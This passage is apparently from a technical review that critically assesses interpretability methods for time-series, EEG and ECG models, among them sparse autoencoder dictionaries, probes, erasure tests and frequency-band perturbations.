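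Removing the penalty raised the switching rate on the hourly dataset ETTh1 only slightly, from 0.086 to 0.091, whereas removing the private dictionaries raised it to 0.145. Since this rate also depends on dictionary width, Liu and Xie made a second comparison using only the 24 strongest features of each patch. On ETTh1, about ten of the 24 carry over to the next patch, compared with seven or eight in an L1 dictionary. On ETTh2, which comes from another electricity transformer, the figures are about 19 and 15. TSAE's features are therefore steadier, but on ETTh1 more than half of the strongest ones still change from one patch to the next.

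### Matching a feature to a statistic

Liu and Xie compute eight statistics for every patch and match each feature to the one that correlates most strongly with its activation. They don't list all eight, but their case study uses five descriptors:

- slope, or how steeply the patch rises or falls
- volatility, or how much it fluctuates
- range, the distance between its lowest and highest values
- curvature, or how much it bends
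- spike, for an isolated extreme value.

Suppose a feature has activations of 2, 0, 1 and 3 on four patches with slopes of −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Its correlation with slope is only 0.37, but its correlation with absolute slope, which ignores the sign, is 1. The feature would therefore be described as "steepness", and calling it an upward-trend feature would be wrong. Two of the shared features that Liu and Xie show also track absolute slope, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.72 on ETTh1. Two private features track the volatility of their own variable, both with a correlation of 0.60.

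Even a correlation of 0.74 leaves 45% of the variation in activation unexplained. The best match may also be ambiguous, because the statistics overlap. In a perfectly straight patch of 16 values, the range is 15 times the absolute slope, so a feature that tracks one also tracks the other. Curved and noisy patches can distinguish the two, but only if the data contain enough of them.

After choosing a statistic, Liu and Xie put it and the activation on a common scale, fit one to the other and report the residual error as the calibration error. This is supposed to measure how consistently the steepness or volatility of a patch increases with activation. For a least-squares line, though, the fraction of variance left unexplained is 1 − r², where r is the correlation, so the calibration error largely duplicates the correlation. On both ETTh1 and ETTh2, the dictionary with the highest correlation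 also has the lowest calibration error. A better test of calibration would fit the line on some recordings and measure its error on others.

### What each test can support

Matching to a statistic is one of six tests in TSEVAL, which Liu and Xie call axes. They designed each to support a separate claim:

| Axis | Measurement | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Error in the reconstructed hidden state | The dictionary preserves most of the hidden state |
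| Coherence | Concentration of a feature's activity in certain variables and contexts | The feature responds to a limited kind of input |
| Calibration | Correlation with the best of eight statistics, and error of the fit | The activation tracks that statistic |
| Forecast sensitivity | Change in forecast error after removing the feature from the reconstruction | The forecast is sensitive to this ablation |
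| Hidden control | Change in the forecast after subtracting the feature from the original hidden state | The effect doesn't depend on the reconstruction |
| Input baselines | Comparison with methods that mark influential stretches of the input | The feature adds something to such a map |

Only calibration is relevant to naming a feature. A feature can track slope closely but have no effect on the forecast, and the forecast may depend on a feature that tracks none of the eight statistics.

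Liu and Xie measure forecast sensitivity as the change in error relative to the full reconstruction, which avoids the flawed baseline in Mishra's ablations.

The hidden control cannot show whether an effect is specific to the feature or would follow from any disturbance of the hidden state, although that is its purpose. Removing feature i from the reconstruction gives ĥ − zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction, and the control uses h − zᵢdᵢ. Both subtract the same vector, so comparing them only shows whether it matters to start from ĥ or h. A control that subtracts a random vector of the same length could rule out a general disturbance. Liu and Xie report no results for this axis or for the input baselines, so their evidence comes from the other four.

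### Better reconstruction, weaker correlation

Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four dictionaries that have no private parts: L1, gated, TopK and JumpReLU. They trained each three times from different random starting points and tuned them all to use about 256 features per patch. These are averages over the three runs, with reconstruction errors multiplied by 1,000:

| Dictionary | Error, ETTh2 | Error, Weather | Correlation, ETTh1 | Correlation, ETTh2 | Correlation, ETTm1 | Correlation, Weather |
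|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAE | 6.04 | 1.70 | 0.541 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.310 |
| L1 | 7.99 | 1.85 | 0.653 | 0.600 | 0.565 | 0.310 |
| Gated | 8.19 | 2.10 | 0.523 | 0.604 | 0.548 | 0.319 |
| TopK | 9.88 | 3.84 | 0.622 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.312 |
| JumpReLU | 10.86 | 4.49 | 0.587 | 0.752 | 0.568 | 0.321 |

TSAE reconstructs PatchTST's hidden states best on all four datasets, although its 1% lead over L1 on ETTh1 is smaller than the variation between runs. It also changes the forecasts least. When its reconstructions replace the hidden states, the mean squared change in the forecasts is 0.25% to 0.51% of their variance, so TSAE is a sound basis for ablations.

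Part of this lead may come from the set-up. Only TSAE had a second round of training that rewards preserving the forecasts. TSAE is also larger, with a planned 1,792 + 7 × 256 = 3,584 features on ETT, compared with 2,048 in each of the other dictionaries, although any one hidden state can use only 2,048 of TSAE's features. The lead also depends on the forecaster. On DLinear, a simple linear model, the gated and JumpReLU dictionaries reconstruct better than TSAE.

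The dictionary that reconstructs best is rarely the one whose features best match the statistics. On ETTh2, JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the highest correlation with the statistics, 0.752 compared with TSAE's 0.571, a gap well beyond the variation between runs. Choosing a dictionary by how well the eight statistics describe its features would therefore favor JumpReLU, which loses more of what the forecaster computes.

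A high correlation may even be a sign that features are coarse. For example, if five patches have steepness 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a feature with activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a correlation of 1 with steepness. Another dictionary might use separate features for gentle, moderate and steep patches. The feature for moderate patches, with activations 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, has a correlation of zero, and one that responds only to the steepest patch has a correlation of 0.71. Each of these narrow features has a clear meaning, but a lower linear correlation with steepness than the broad one. It is unknown whether this explains the result on ETTh2. One could find out by plotting activation against each statistic and looking for peaks as well as straight lines.

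On Weather, all five dictionaries have correlations between 0.310 and 0.321, even though the worst reconstruction error is more than twice the best. Reducing reconstruction error evidently doesn't raise the correlation. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in activation. We infer that the main limit is the list of statistics, which Liu and Xie acknowledge may miss meanings specific to a field. Some features may respond to shapes that aren't on the list. Others may depend on earlier patches, which PatchTST can access through attention but which a statistic of the current patch leaves out.

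The low figure could mean either that the features have other meanings or that they have no stable meaning. A longer list of statistics suited to the field, like the 63 in one study of brain signals, would help distinguish these possibilities. It would also reduce the number of features that share a description. TSAE uses 205 to 251 features per patch on these datasets, so if each active feature were described by one of eight statistics, at least 25 would share each description on average.

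### Removing features with a matched control

Liu and Xie also tested whether features that match a statistic matter more to the forecast than features that don't. They paired each of some highly correlated features with a control that had a lower correlation but an activation rate within a factor of 1.4. They then set each feature to zero in the reconstruction and measured how much the forecast changed.

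The match rules out the explanation that a chosen feature affects the forecast more only because it is active more often. For shared features, removing the chosen feature moved the forecast 2.04 to 2.40 times as far as removing its control, depending on the dataset. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on ETTh1 but only 1.06 on ETTh2 and 1.30 on ETTm1, which suggests an effect on the first dataset and little on the other two.

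Two features that are active equally often can still differ in strength, and removing the stronger one disturbs the forecast more. A ratio of 2 could therefore arise simply because the chosen features had activations twice as large. Liu and Xie used the 12 patches with the highest activations for each feature, which makes such differences more likely to matter. Pairing features by the length of the vector removed, as Liu and Deng did for language models, would rule out this explanation.

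The chosen features are also not typical, because Liu and Xie picked them for their strong correlations, from one of the three training runs. They present the case study as evidence about selected features only, and we don't know what share of the dictionary would pass the same test. The ratio also does not confirm a description, because it measures how far the forecast moved but not how its shape changed, such as whether it became flatter.

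A ratio also doesn't show the size of the effect. In a single-layer PatchTST, Yıldırım amplified the ten most active features of each dictionary fivefold. On data scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this moved the forecasts by 0.031 on average and by 0.061 at most. If features in Liu and Xie's model have similarly small effects, an edit that moves the forecast twice as far as a control may still hardly move it. The comparison is indirect, because Yıldırım edited activations inside the feed-forward module instead of the hidden states for each patch.

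Making Yıldırım's dictionaries eight times as large changed the forecast error by 0.214% on average. For the ETT datasets, hidden states with 16 entries gave forecasts fairly close to the published results. PatchTST may have few patterns to represent on these benchmarks. In that case, a dictionary of 2,048 features would divide those few patterns finely, and a short list of shape statistics would describe its features better than it would describe those of a model trained on more varied data.

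### Prototypes learned from recordings

The vocabulary can come from the recordings instead of a fixed list. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* with ConceptTime, a classifier whose decisions must pass through a small set of concepts. It does not explain the features of an existing network.

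ConceptTime starts with a forecaster that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next measurement x. The surprise, for a single variable, is

s = ½ [log σ² + (x − μ)²/σ²]

A miss of 2 gives a surprise of 7.3 when the forecast has a narrow spread (σ = 0.5), but 1.2 when the spread is wide (σ = 2). ConceptTime divides the recording into a set number of segments by placing boundaries where the total surprise is greatest, subject to limits on segment length. It summarises each segment by what the forecaster predicted, what the errors looked like and when they occurred. A clustering method then groups the summaries around at most 32 prototypes. The classifier's only input is how close each segment is to each prototype.

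A flat stretch after a quiet period and a flat stretch after a spike can therefore belong to different concepts, even though the slope or range of the stretch would be the same in both cases. TSAE's statistics don't capture this kind of context.

ConceptTime detected epileptic seizures in brain recordings with 98.4% accuracy. Of its eight prototypes, C2 was the most common in seizure recordings and C7 in the others. In one seizure recording, five of eight segments fell where the forecaster predicts poorly, while in one recording without a seizure, seven of eight fell where it predicts well.

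Calling C2 "seizure activity" would name it after the label it goes with, without describing what the signal does. The prototype is a list of averages, so learning more about it means looking at the segments closest to it, which brings back the problem of reading plots. These segments may not look alike, because different waveforms can be equally predictable. Abeywickrama and colleagues concede that the meaning of a prototype depends on human interpretation after training. If C2 has no name, a doctor can't look it up or compare it with a textbook pattern, and C2 could be something else in another hospital's model.

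However, ConceptTime can detect when its vocabulary fits badly. If a segment is far from every prototype, the model can leave the recording unclassified. On smartphone movement data, this distance separated normal recordings from ones with added noise, with an AUROC of 0.864 for weak noise and 0.992 for strong noise. TSAE's matching always produces a best statistic, and a weak correlation is the only sign that it may be a poor match.

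In the smartphone data, summaries based on the shape of the raw signal identified the wearer's activity 42.7% of the time. With the same segments and the same number of prototypes, summaries based on the forecaster's means and variances reached 87.7%. For seizures, the gap was much smaller, 94.6% compared with 96.4%.

Abeywickrama and colleagues take such results as evidence that departures from prediction are more informative than shape. We think the large gap may have a simpler cause. The forecaster's average prediction for each sensor reflects the signal's level, and a phone worn at the waist measures gravity, so the level helps to distinguish lying down from standing. Shape statistics such as autocorrelation and range ignore level. Adding each sensor's plain average to them would show how much of the 45-point gap is due to departures from prediction. Whether the gap is due to those departures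 or to level, shape statistics can omit the information that matters most for a task.

### Formulas in temporal logic

A formula can describe a pattern exactly without giving it a name. Signal temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how machines should behave, combines conditions on measurements with "and", "not" and expressions of time. Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Stars*, give the example of a room that reaches 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stays above 22 degrees for an hour:

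F[0,10] (T ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,60] T ≥ 22)

F means "at some time in this interval", G means "throughout this interval", and ∧ means "and".

Such a formula also yields a number, its robustness, which measures how much a series satisfies or violates it. The robustness of T ≥ 25 is T − 25. "And" takes the smaller of its two values, G takes the smallest value over its interval, and F takes the largest. Suppose the room peaks at 26 degrees after 8 minutes and then drops to a low of 22.4 degrees at minute 30. The two conditions hold by 1 and 0.4 degrees, so the robustness is 0.4. If the low were 21.5 degrees, the robustness would be −0.5.

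Ferfoglia and colleagues built a classifier, STELLE, whose concepts are formulas of this kind. They generate formulas at random from the grammar, limit their size, and compute their robustness on a fixed collection of signals. They keep a new formula only if its pattern of robustness differs enough from those already chosen, and prefer the simpler of two that behave alike. After classifying a series, STELLE picks the formulas that best distinguish its class, adjusts their thresholds and simplifies them. For instance,

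¬ G[0,20] G[5,10] (x ≤ 0.3)

becomes F[5,30] (x > 0.3), or "x exceeds 0.3 at some point between steps 5 and 30".

Anyone can check this description on a new recording without access to the model, which is impossible with prototype C2. But it doesn't connect the feature to what people know. If x is the acceleration of a wrist, we can't tell from the formula whether exceeding 0.3 means waving, falling or putting on a coat. Someone who knows the field still has to recognise the event, though a precise condition helps them more than a cluster number does.

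Threshold formulas also describe some patterns, such as jumps and plateaus, more easily than others, such as cycles. A formula for a 24-step cycle might require every stretch of 24 steps to contain a value above 1 and a value below −1, but plain noise can meet that condition too. A frequency statistic would separate the cycle from noise more easily.

Robustness is computed from the raw signal by a fixed rule, so it is a signal statistic. Researchers could add formulas to TSAE's list and match features to them as with slope, though none of these studies has tried this. Thousands of formulas would cover many more patterns than eight statistics, but they would also produce more accidental matches, so researchers would have to choose a formula on one set of recordings and test it on another.

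## Frequency bands in brain-signal models

Liu and Xie had to choose their own shape statistics for their forecasting features. Researchers who study brain recordings already have a vocabulary, because neurologists have sorted brain waves by frequency for about a century, and a computer can measure each kind with a fixed formula. The features of a brain-signal model should therefore be among the easier ones to name. One study from 2026 searched three models for 63 established signal statistics, and another examined whether a feature that reacts to the removal of alpha waves should be called "alpha".

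### Bands and rhythms

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages at electrodes on the scalp, and each electrode produces one series, called a channel. Hans Berger made the first human recording on 6 July 1924. According to *Unified theory of alpha, mu, and tau rhythms via eigenmodes of brain activity*, he observed that the most prominent part of the signal in healthy, awake adults is the alpha rhythm, a wave of about 10 cycles per second (10 hertz, or Hz). *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* links delta waves (up to 4 Hz) with deep sleep, theta (4 to 7 Hz) with drowsiness, alpha (8 to 12 Hz) with relaxed wakefulness, and beta (13 to 30 Hz) with active or anxious thinking. Waves faster than beta are called gamma.

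The exact limits of these bands are conventions. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBraM* that some researchers end alpha at 12 Hz and others at 13, and that alpha frequency can differ between people by several hertz. A standard glossary for clinical EEG counts a wave of exactly 13 Hz as alpha, and Kane, Acharya and colleagues (2019) start beta just above that in *Corrigendum to "A revised glossary of terms most commonly used by clinical electroencephalographers"*. The study of 63 statistics counts a 13 Hz wave as beta.

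The glossary also distinguishes the alpha band from the alpha rhythm. *Traduzione e adattamento alla lingua italiana del glossario dei termini* (Strigaro, Bisulli and colleagues, 2022) reprints its definitions alongside an Italian translation. The band is the range from 8 to 13 Hz. The rhythm must also occur over the back of the head in someone who is awake. It is clearest with the eyes closed, and attention or mental effort weakens it. Some waves in the alpha band don't meet these conditions, such as the mu rhythm and the activity in alpha coma. A feature could therefore be correctly named "alpha band" but not "alpha rhythm". Filtering out 8 to 12 Hz removes both the alpha rhythm and other activity in that range.

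The power in a band can change without any rhythm being present. Brain signals have a background whose power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/fˣ. The exponent x varies with age, sleep and other conditions, as *How to Improve the Reliability of Aperiodic Parameter Estimates in M/EEG* explains. With x = 1, the background is 3.3 times as strong at 6 Hz (theta) as at 20 Hz (beta), and with x = 1.5 it is 6.1 times as strong. The ratio of theta to beta power, a common EEG statistic, therefore nearly doubles although no theta wave has appeared. *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity* makes this objection to band ratios in general. A feature that tracks such a ratio might be responding to the slope of the background.

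### Sixty-three statistics

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) is an audit of CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, three models pretrained on EEG without labels. It doesn't use sparse autoencoders. The researchers took their vocabulary from decades of clinical and neuroscience work and looked for each entry in the hidden states:

| Family | Number of statistics | Examples |
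|---|---|---|
| Time domain | 10 | Variance, zero crossings, distance from lowest to highest value |
| Frequency | 16 | Energy in each of the five bands, theta–beta ratio |
| Time-frequency | 11 | How much the strength of each band fluctuates |
| Complexity | 7 | Variety of short up-and-down patterns |
| Cross-frequency coupling | 5 | Whether gamma strength depends on the phase of theta waves |
| Cross-channel | 14 | Correlation between electrodes |

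The researchers calculate the energy in a band by adding up the signal's power at each frequency in it. They summarise most statistics across the electrodes with six numbers, including the mean, the median and the maximum.

Some entries overlap by construction. For example,

log(P_θ / P_β) = log P_θ − log P_β

where P_θ and P_β are the energies in the theta and beta bands. If a linear probe can recover the average of both terms on the right, it can recover the average ratio by subtraction, so finding the ratio in a model adds little. The names are not always exact either. To save computing time, the researchers replaced several complexity measures with simpler formulas. Their "sample entropy" comes from the average sizes of the signal's first and second differences, whereas the textbook measure counts how often similar stretches recur. Someone who looked up the name would find the definition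 of a different quantity.

### What the models encode and what they use

The audit covers five tasks: recognising depression, detecting stress during mental arithmetic, scoring sleep stages, detecting seizures and classifying seizure types. Three models, five tasks and 63 statistics give 945 cases. For each case, the researchers trained a linear probe at each of the model's 12 layers and kept the layer with the best result. They counted a statistic as encoded if the probe predicted at least 4% of its variation on validation data, clearly beat probes trained on shuffled or random targets, and met two smaller conditions. The statistic met these criteria in 847 cases (89.6%).

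This threshold is low, since a probe can pass by predicting only 4% of the variation. Probes for the frequency family typically predicted 70% to 85% in every combination of model and task. The models also encoded time-domain and complexity statistics widely, and coupling and cross-channel statistics moderately well.

The researchers see this as a sign that the models recover the clinical vocabulary without any built-in bias towards it. That goes too far for LaBraM, because its pretraining rewarded it for representing frequency content. Xie and colleagues describe how LaBraM learned to predict codes from a tokenizer trained to reconstruct the amplitude and phase of each patch's frequencies. CSBrain and CBraMod learned to reconstruct masked waveforms, so the finding is more informative for them, though a comparison with untrained networks would strengthen it.

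The researchers separately tested whether a model uses a statistic, by erasing directions from its hidden state. They calculated the covariance of each entry of the hidden state with the statistic, and removed the directions in which the two vary together. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, whose covariances with alpha energy are 3 and 4. The direction to remove, scaled to length one, is (0.6, 0.8). If a recording's hidden state differs from the average by (2, 1), this difference has a component of 2 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.8 = 2 along that direction. Subtracting 2 · (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the erased direction. The researchers then ran the rest of the network as usual and measured how much worse the model did on its task.

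A statistic counted as used if the model encoded it and erasing it lowered the score on test recordings by a statistically significant amount, and by more than erasing a random subspace did. Models used the statistic in 648 cases, or 68.6%. In another 199, the model encoded the statistic, but the erasure test did not show that the model used it. All three models used 50 of the 63 statistics on at least two tasks.

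The researchers describe the frequency family as dominant because its statistics are the most widely encoded and cause the largest total drop. But the family also has the most members, which raises any total. Counting cases from the audit's tables puts coupling statistics first. The models used them in 80% of cases, compared with 79% for frequency statistics, 74% for complexity, 71% for time-domain, 58% for time-frequency and 57% for cross-channel. Other vocabularies therefore pass this test as well as the band vocabulary, although coupling statistics themselves compare one band with another.

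There are several reasons to read "used" cautiously. Erasing one statistic partly erases every other statistic correlated with it. The researchers checked for near-duplicates within each family and found that the family averages hardly changed, but statistics in different families can also be correlated, such as the energy in a band and the overall variance. For LaBraM on seizure types, erasing any one of six statistics, as different as gamma power and the fluctuation of delta waves, lowered the score by exactly 0.529, to 0.17. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets that score on three equally common classes. The researchers call this saturation. We infer that each of these erasures broke the classifier completely, so we cannot tell from the size of the drop which of the six mattered most.

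The random subspace is also a weak control. A random six-dimensional subspace contains on average only 3% of the squared length of these models' 200-entry hidden states. The erased directions probably contain much more. If two directions are equally correlated with a statistic but one has ten times the spread, its covariance with the statistic is ten times as large. The method, a simplified version of LEACE, omits the step that would correct for this. Erasing a statistic may therefore do more damage simply because it removes a longer vector, as with the unmatched ablations of Chronos.

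The significance test also has a weakness, because the researchers resampled segments of recordings rather than people. The 192 segments in the stress test set come from only four people. Segments from the same person resemble one another, so an effect could be significant by this test and still not appear in other people.

### How much of the performance the vocabulary explains

To see whether the used statistics could replace the model, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on those statistics alone. They expressed its success as a closure ratio:

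closure = (score of statistics − score of random numbers) / (score of model − score of random numbers)

On sleep stages, for instance, CSBrain scored 0.792, the statistics 0.741 and random numbers 0.191. The statistics thus beat random numbers by 0.550 and CSBrain beat them by 0.601, which gives a closure of 0.550/0.601, or 0.92. The average closure over all models and tasks was 0.79.

The audit also contains scores for a classifier that uses only the energies in the five bands. The researchers did not calculate closure for it, but their published scores allow us to:

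| Task | Closure, statistics the model uses | Closure, five band energies (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sleep stages | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Seizure detection | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Seizure types | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Stress | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The five band energies thus account for as much of the performance as the longer list of statistics. The other statistics clearly help only for sleep stages. The longer list probably does worse on seizure types because a classifier with many inputs can fit accidental patterns when it has only 109 training recordings. For LaBraM on seizure types, the band energies score 0.693 and the model 0.700, so there is hardly any advantage left to explain. These results weaken the researchers' suggestion that 25% to 55% of the models' advantage on seizure types and stress lies outside the vocabulary they tested and could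 lead to new concepts.

A high closure ratio also doesn't show that the model uses these statistics to reach its answers. On the depression data, Xie and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.945 with an untrained network and a linear classifier. By the audit's formula, that would be a closure of about 0.9, even though the network had learned nothing from EEG. Almost any reasonable summary of these recordings seems to separate the two groups. It would be more informative to check whether predictions from the statistics are wrong in the same cases as the model's.

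Researchers can also build frequency bands into a model's training. Xie and colleagues trained SpecBraM to predict the energy of masked patches in five frequency bands instead of reconstructing their waveforms. With the same network, data and training steps, this raised the accuracy of a linear classifier of sleep stages by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, but it gave no consistent advantage on tasks involving imagined movements, depression or alertness.

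A model that predicts band energies would make features easier to name than a forecaster that outputs bins, because its outputs already have established names. One could remove a feature and see which band's predicted energy changes. Xie and colleagues did not try this, and their filters show that a name chosen this way could be wrong. Their slowest filter is nominally centred on 2 Hz, in the delta band, but its response peaks at about 4.6 Hz, in the theta band. Judging by the nominal centre, a feature that changed this output would seem to be about delta waves. Because of this mismatch, Xie and colleagues avoid the traditional names and call the outputs narrow-band energies.

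### Removing alpha waves from the input

One can also make the edit in the recording itself by filtering out a band and seeing which features of a sparse dictionary change. A feature that reacts to the loss of the alpha band is an obvious candidate for the name "alpha". Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, separate three claims that this name can blur together:

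- Sensitivity means that features change when someone edits the input.
- Specificity means that they change more when alpha is removed than after a range of other edits of the same size.
- Meaning is what a feature represents, which is what a name such as "alpha feature" is supposed to state.

They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active features on two EEG models, CBraMod and REVE, and on DINOv3, a model trained on pictures. DINOv3 received each recording as an image with one row per channel. The recordings came from three datasets: BCI-IV-2a, a standard set for brain–computer interfaces, one on mental arithmetic and one on imagined speech. They used early, middle and late layers of each model, which gave 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer.

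In each combination, Cao and colleagues removed the alpha band, from 8 to 12 Hz, and separately an equally wide control band from 30 to 34 Hz. They measured how often each feature was active before and after. If f_j is the share of tokens on which feature j is active, their response ratio is

R = mean over j of |f_j(no alpha) − f_j(original)| / mean over j of |f_j(no control band) − f_j(original)|

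Suppose there are three features, active on 10%, 20% and 30% of tokens. Removing the alpha band changes these shares to 14%, 18% and 28%, and removing the control band changes them to 11%, 19% and 30%. The absolute changes add up to 8 percentage points for alpha and 2 for the control, so R = 8/2 = 4.

TopK fixes the number of active features per token, so the rises and falls in this example must cancel out. The ratio therefore uses absolute changes. The fixed number also means that the first feature might become more active only because the other two dropped out and freed a place for it, without representing anything about alpha. Cao and colleagues list this as a limit of their measure. Another limit is that R averages over the whole dictionary, so even a high value doesn't identify a particular feature that represents alpha.

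At full strength, removing alpha changed the features more than removing the control band in all 27 combinations, with an average ratio of 7.33. Nine of those combinations used DINOv3, a model pretrained on pictures and so unlikely to have learned a concept of alpha waves. This makes the result weaker evidence for a special response to alpha than it appears.

### Making the two edits equally large

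Removing the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) changes a recording much more than removing the control band (30 to 34 Hz), because the power of brain signals falls with frequency. Measured by the length of the difference between the original and edited signals, the change was 8.25 times as large for alpha as for the control band in BCI-IV-2a, 6.05 times as large in mental arithmetic and 3.39 times as large in imagined speech. A larger response to removing alpha could therefore simply be the result of the larger edit.

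Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit in each trial until both were equal. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they define the distortion of an edited signal x′ as

D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²

and blend the edited signal with the original x:

x(λ) = (1 − λ)x + λx′

The blended signal differs from the original by λ(x′ − x), so halving λ halves the length of the difference and reduces D to a quarter. To make the alpha edit match the control, the weight has to be

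λ = √(D_control / D_alpha)

If removing alpha changes the signal 8.25 times as much in length as removing the control does, D_alpha is about 68 times D_control, and λ = 1/√68 ≈ 1/8.25 ≈ 0.12. This matches the median weight that Cao and colleagues report for BCI-IV-2a. For the other two datasets, the same calculation gives 0.17 and 0.29, compared with reported medians of 0.15 and 0.36. Some difference is expected because Cao and colleagues matched each trial separately, and the overall ratios don't show variation between trials.

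After matching, the average response ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42. It was above one in 19 of the 27 combinations, and the median was 1.24. Averaging over the layers gives these ratios:

| Model | BCI-IV-2a | Mental arithmetic | Imagined speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| REVE | 1.62 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.39 |

Most of the apparent preference for alpha came from the larger edit. The rest depends heavily on imagined speech. Without those recordings, the average ratio is 1.15, and 10 of 18 combinations are above one. REVE is the only model above one in all nine of its combinations. DINOv3 averages 1.02 across its nine, about what one would expect from a model with no special response to alpha, but even its ratio is above one on imagined speech. Something about those recordings may raise the ratio regardless of what the model has learned.

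We infer that the lower ratio in BCI-IV-2a may partly reflect how little the matched edit weakened alpha. With a weight of 0.12, the edit removed 12% of the alpha wave's height, compared with about a third in imagined speech and more in the remaining dataset. The matched test therefore compares a slight weakening of alpha with the complete loss of the control band, and a feature that switches off only when alpha nearly disappears would hardly react to the weakening. The three datasets also differ in other ways, so we can't tell whether this explains the lower ratio.

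Equal distortion is also only one way to define edits of equal size. Reducing a wave to 88% of its height removes about 23% of its energy. If the filters work perfectly, the full alpha band in BCI-IV-2a has 68 times the energy of the control band, so even the matched alpha edit removes roughly 15 times as much energy as the control. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their matching doesn't equalise energy. They also divided the full-strength responses by the size of each edit. Dividing by the length of the change gave an average ratio of 1.32, with 17 of the 27 combinations above one. Dividing by the energy removed gave an average of 0.28, with none above one. Whether these features react especially strongly to alpha therefore depends on how the size of an edit is defined. Matching the edits beforehand is still better than dividing the responses afterwards, because the response to a full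 edit, divided by some number, may not equal the response to a smaller edit.

The full-strength result shows sensitivity, as Cao and colleagues use the term. The matched result also shows that the dictionaries react somewhat more to alpha than to one other band, 30 to 34 Hz, but showing specificity would require many control bands. These models may respond little to 30 to 34 Hz, in which case removing theta or beta waves might also give a ratio above one.

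The statistical support is also thin. The test sets contain 2, 4 and 15 people. Cao and colleagues resampled these people and obtained an interval of 1.29 to 1.49 for the average ratio, but two people allow only three possible samples: one person twice, the other twice, or both. They say the interval describes how stable the ratio is among these subjects, not the range to expect for new ones. The 27 combinations share the same recordings and models, and most rest on a single trained autoencoder, so the 19 successes out of 27 aren't independent.

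### Alpha power in unedited recordings

A feature that represents alpha power should be more active in unedited recordings with more alpha power. To check this, Cao and colleagues completely removed each of six frequency bands in turn and selected features whose activity changed much more when they removed the alpha band (8 to 13 Hz) than it did on average for the other bands. They left out features that were easily disturbed by missing channels. They then paired each selected feature with an unused one that was about equally active, and calculated how each correlated with the share of alpha power across the original recordings.

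The selected features had an average correlation of −0.073, and the average was negative in 23 of the 27 combinations. If anything, they were slightly less active when alpha was stronger. Because strong positive and negative correlations can average out to near zero, Cao and colleagues also averaged the absolute values. This average was 0.143 for the selected features and 0.101 for their partners, and it was higher for the selected features in all 27 combinations.

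The selected features seem to be very weakly related to alpha power. A correlation of 0.143 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a feature's activity. Cao and colleagues also selected the features using full-strength edits, which favour features that react to large changes of any kind. They chose the features partly on recordings that they then used for the correlations, so this is not a test on new data.

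The low correlation is evidence that these features don't simply detect alpha power, but they could still be related to alpha in other ways. Cao and colleagues measured alpha power over the whole head, and note that a feature might respond to short bursts of alpha, a particular phase, alpha in one region, or the absence of alpha. The negative correlations are consistent with features that become active when attention suppresses alpha, though "attention" or "eyes open" might be a better name for those features.

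The clinical definition suggests a more direct test of whether a feature represents the alpha rhythm. Such a feature should respond mainly to signals from electrodes at the back of the head, becoming more active when a person closes their eyes and less active when they concentrate. It should not respond to waves of the same frequency that lack this pattern, such as the mu rhythm. Neither study tested a feature against these conditions.

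## Diagnoses and waveform segments in a heart-signal model

Heart recordings have an even richer established vocabulary than brain recordings. Cardiologists have names for disorders, the intervals between waves and each part of a single beat, and recording machines print many of these names automatically. *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) uses these names to describe a dictionary of 8,192 features from a heart-signal model.

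### The parts of a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and has twelve channels, called leads, which show the same beats from different angles. A normal beat starts with the P wave, a small bump that appears when the heart's upper chambers activate. The QRS complex, a sharp spike that peaks at R, follows when the lower chambers activate. The ST segment comes next and is normally almost flat. It is followed by the T wave, a broader bump that appears as the lower chambers recover. The PR interval is the time between the activation of the upper and lower chambers. It is one of the standard measurements that *ABMA*, a method for classifying heart rhythms, takes from each recording.

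The names in CADENCE come from three places:

| Kind of name | Origin | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Keywords in the report that the ECG machine prints | Atrial fibrillation, premature beats |
| Measurement | Numbers from the machine, often with a cut-off | QRS complex of at least 120 milliseconds, fewer than 60 beats a minute |
| Part of the beat | The lead and the moment in which a feature is active | ST segment in lead V4 |

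Features can be named after parts of the heartbeat without using diagnoses. Software finds the R peaks, and a fixed rule names each feature according to how far from a peak it is most active. These distances are coarse because the model reads the signal in 100-millisecond patches that don't line up with the beats. Under the rule, a feature is "QRS-terminal" if it is most active one patch after the patch containing the peak. This later patch can start anywhere from 0 to 100 milliseconds after the peak, so it may contain the end of the QRS complex or only the ST segment.

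### The model and its dictionary

The model is CSFM. Gu, Tang and colleagues pretrained it to reconstruct masked parts of its input, using heart signals and reports from about 1.7 million people (*Sensing Cardiac Health Across Scenarios and Devices*, 2025). Duan and colleagues used the smallest version, which has six layers and hidden states with 768 entries. Each recording has twelve leads with 100 patches each, so every layer produces 1,200 hidden states per recording.

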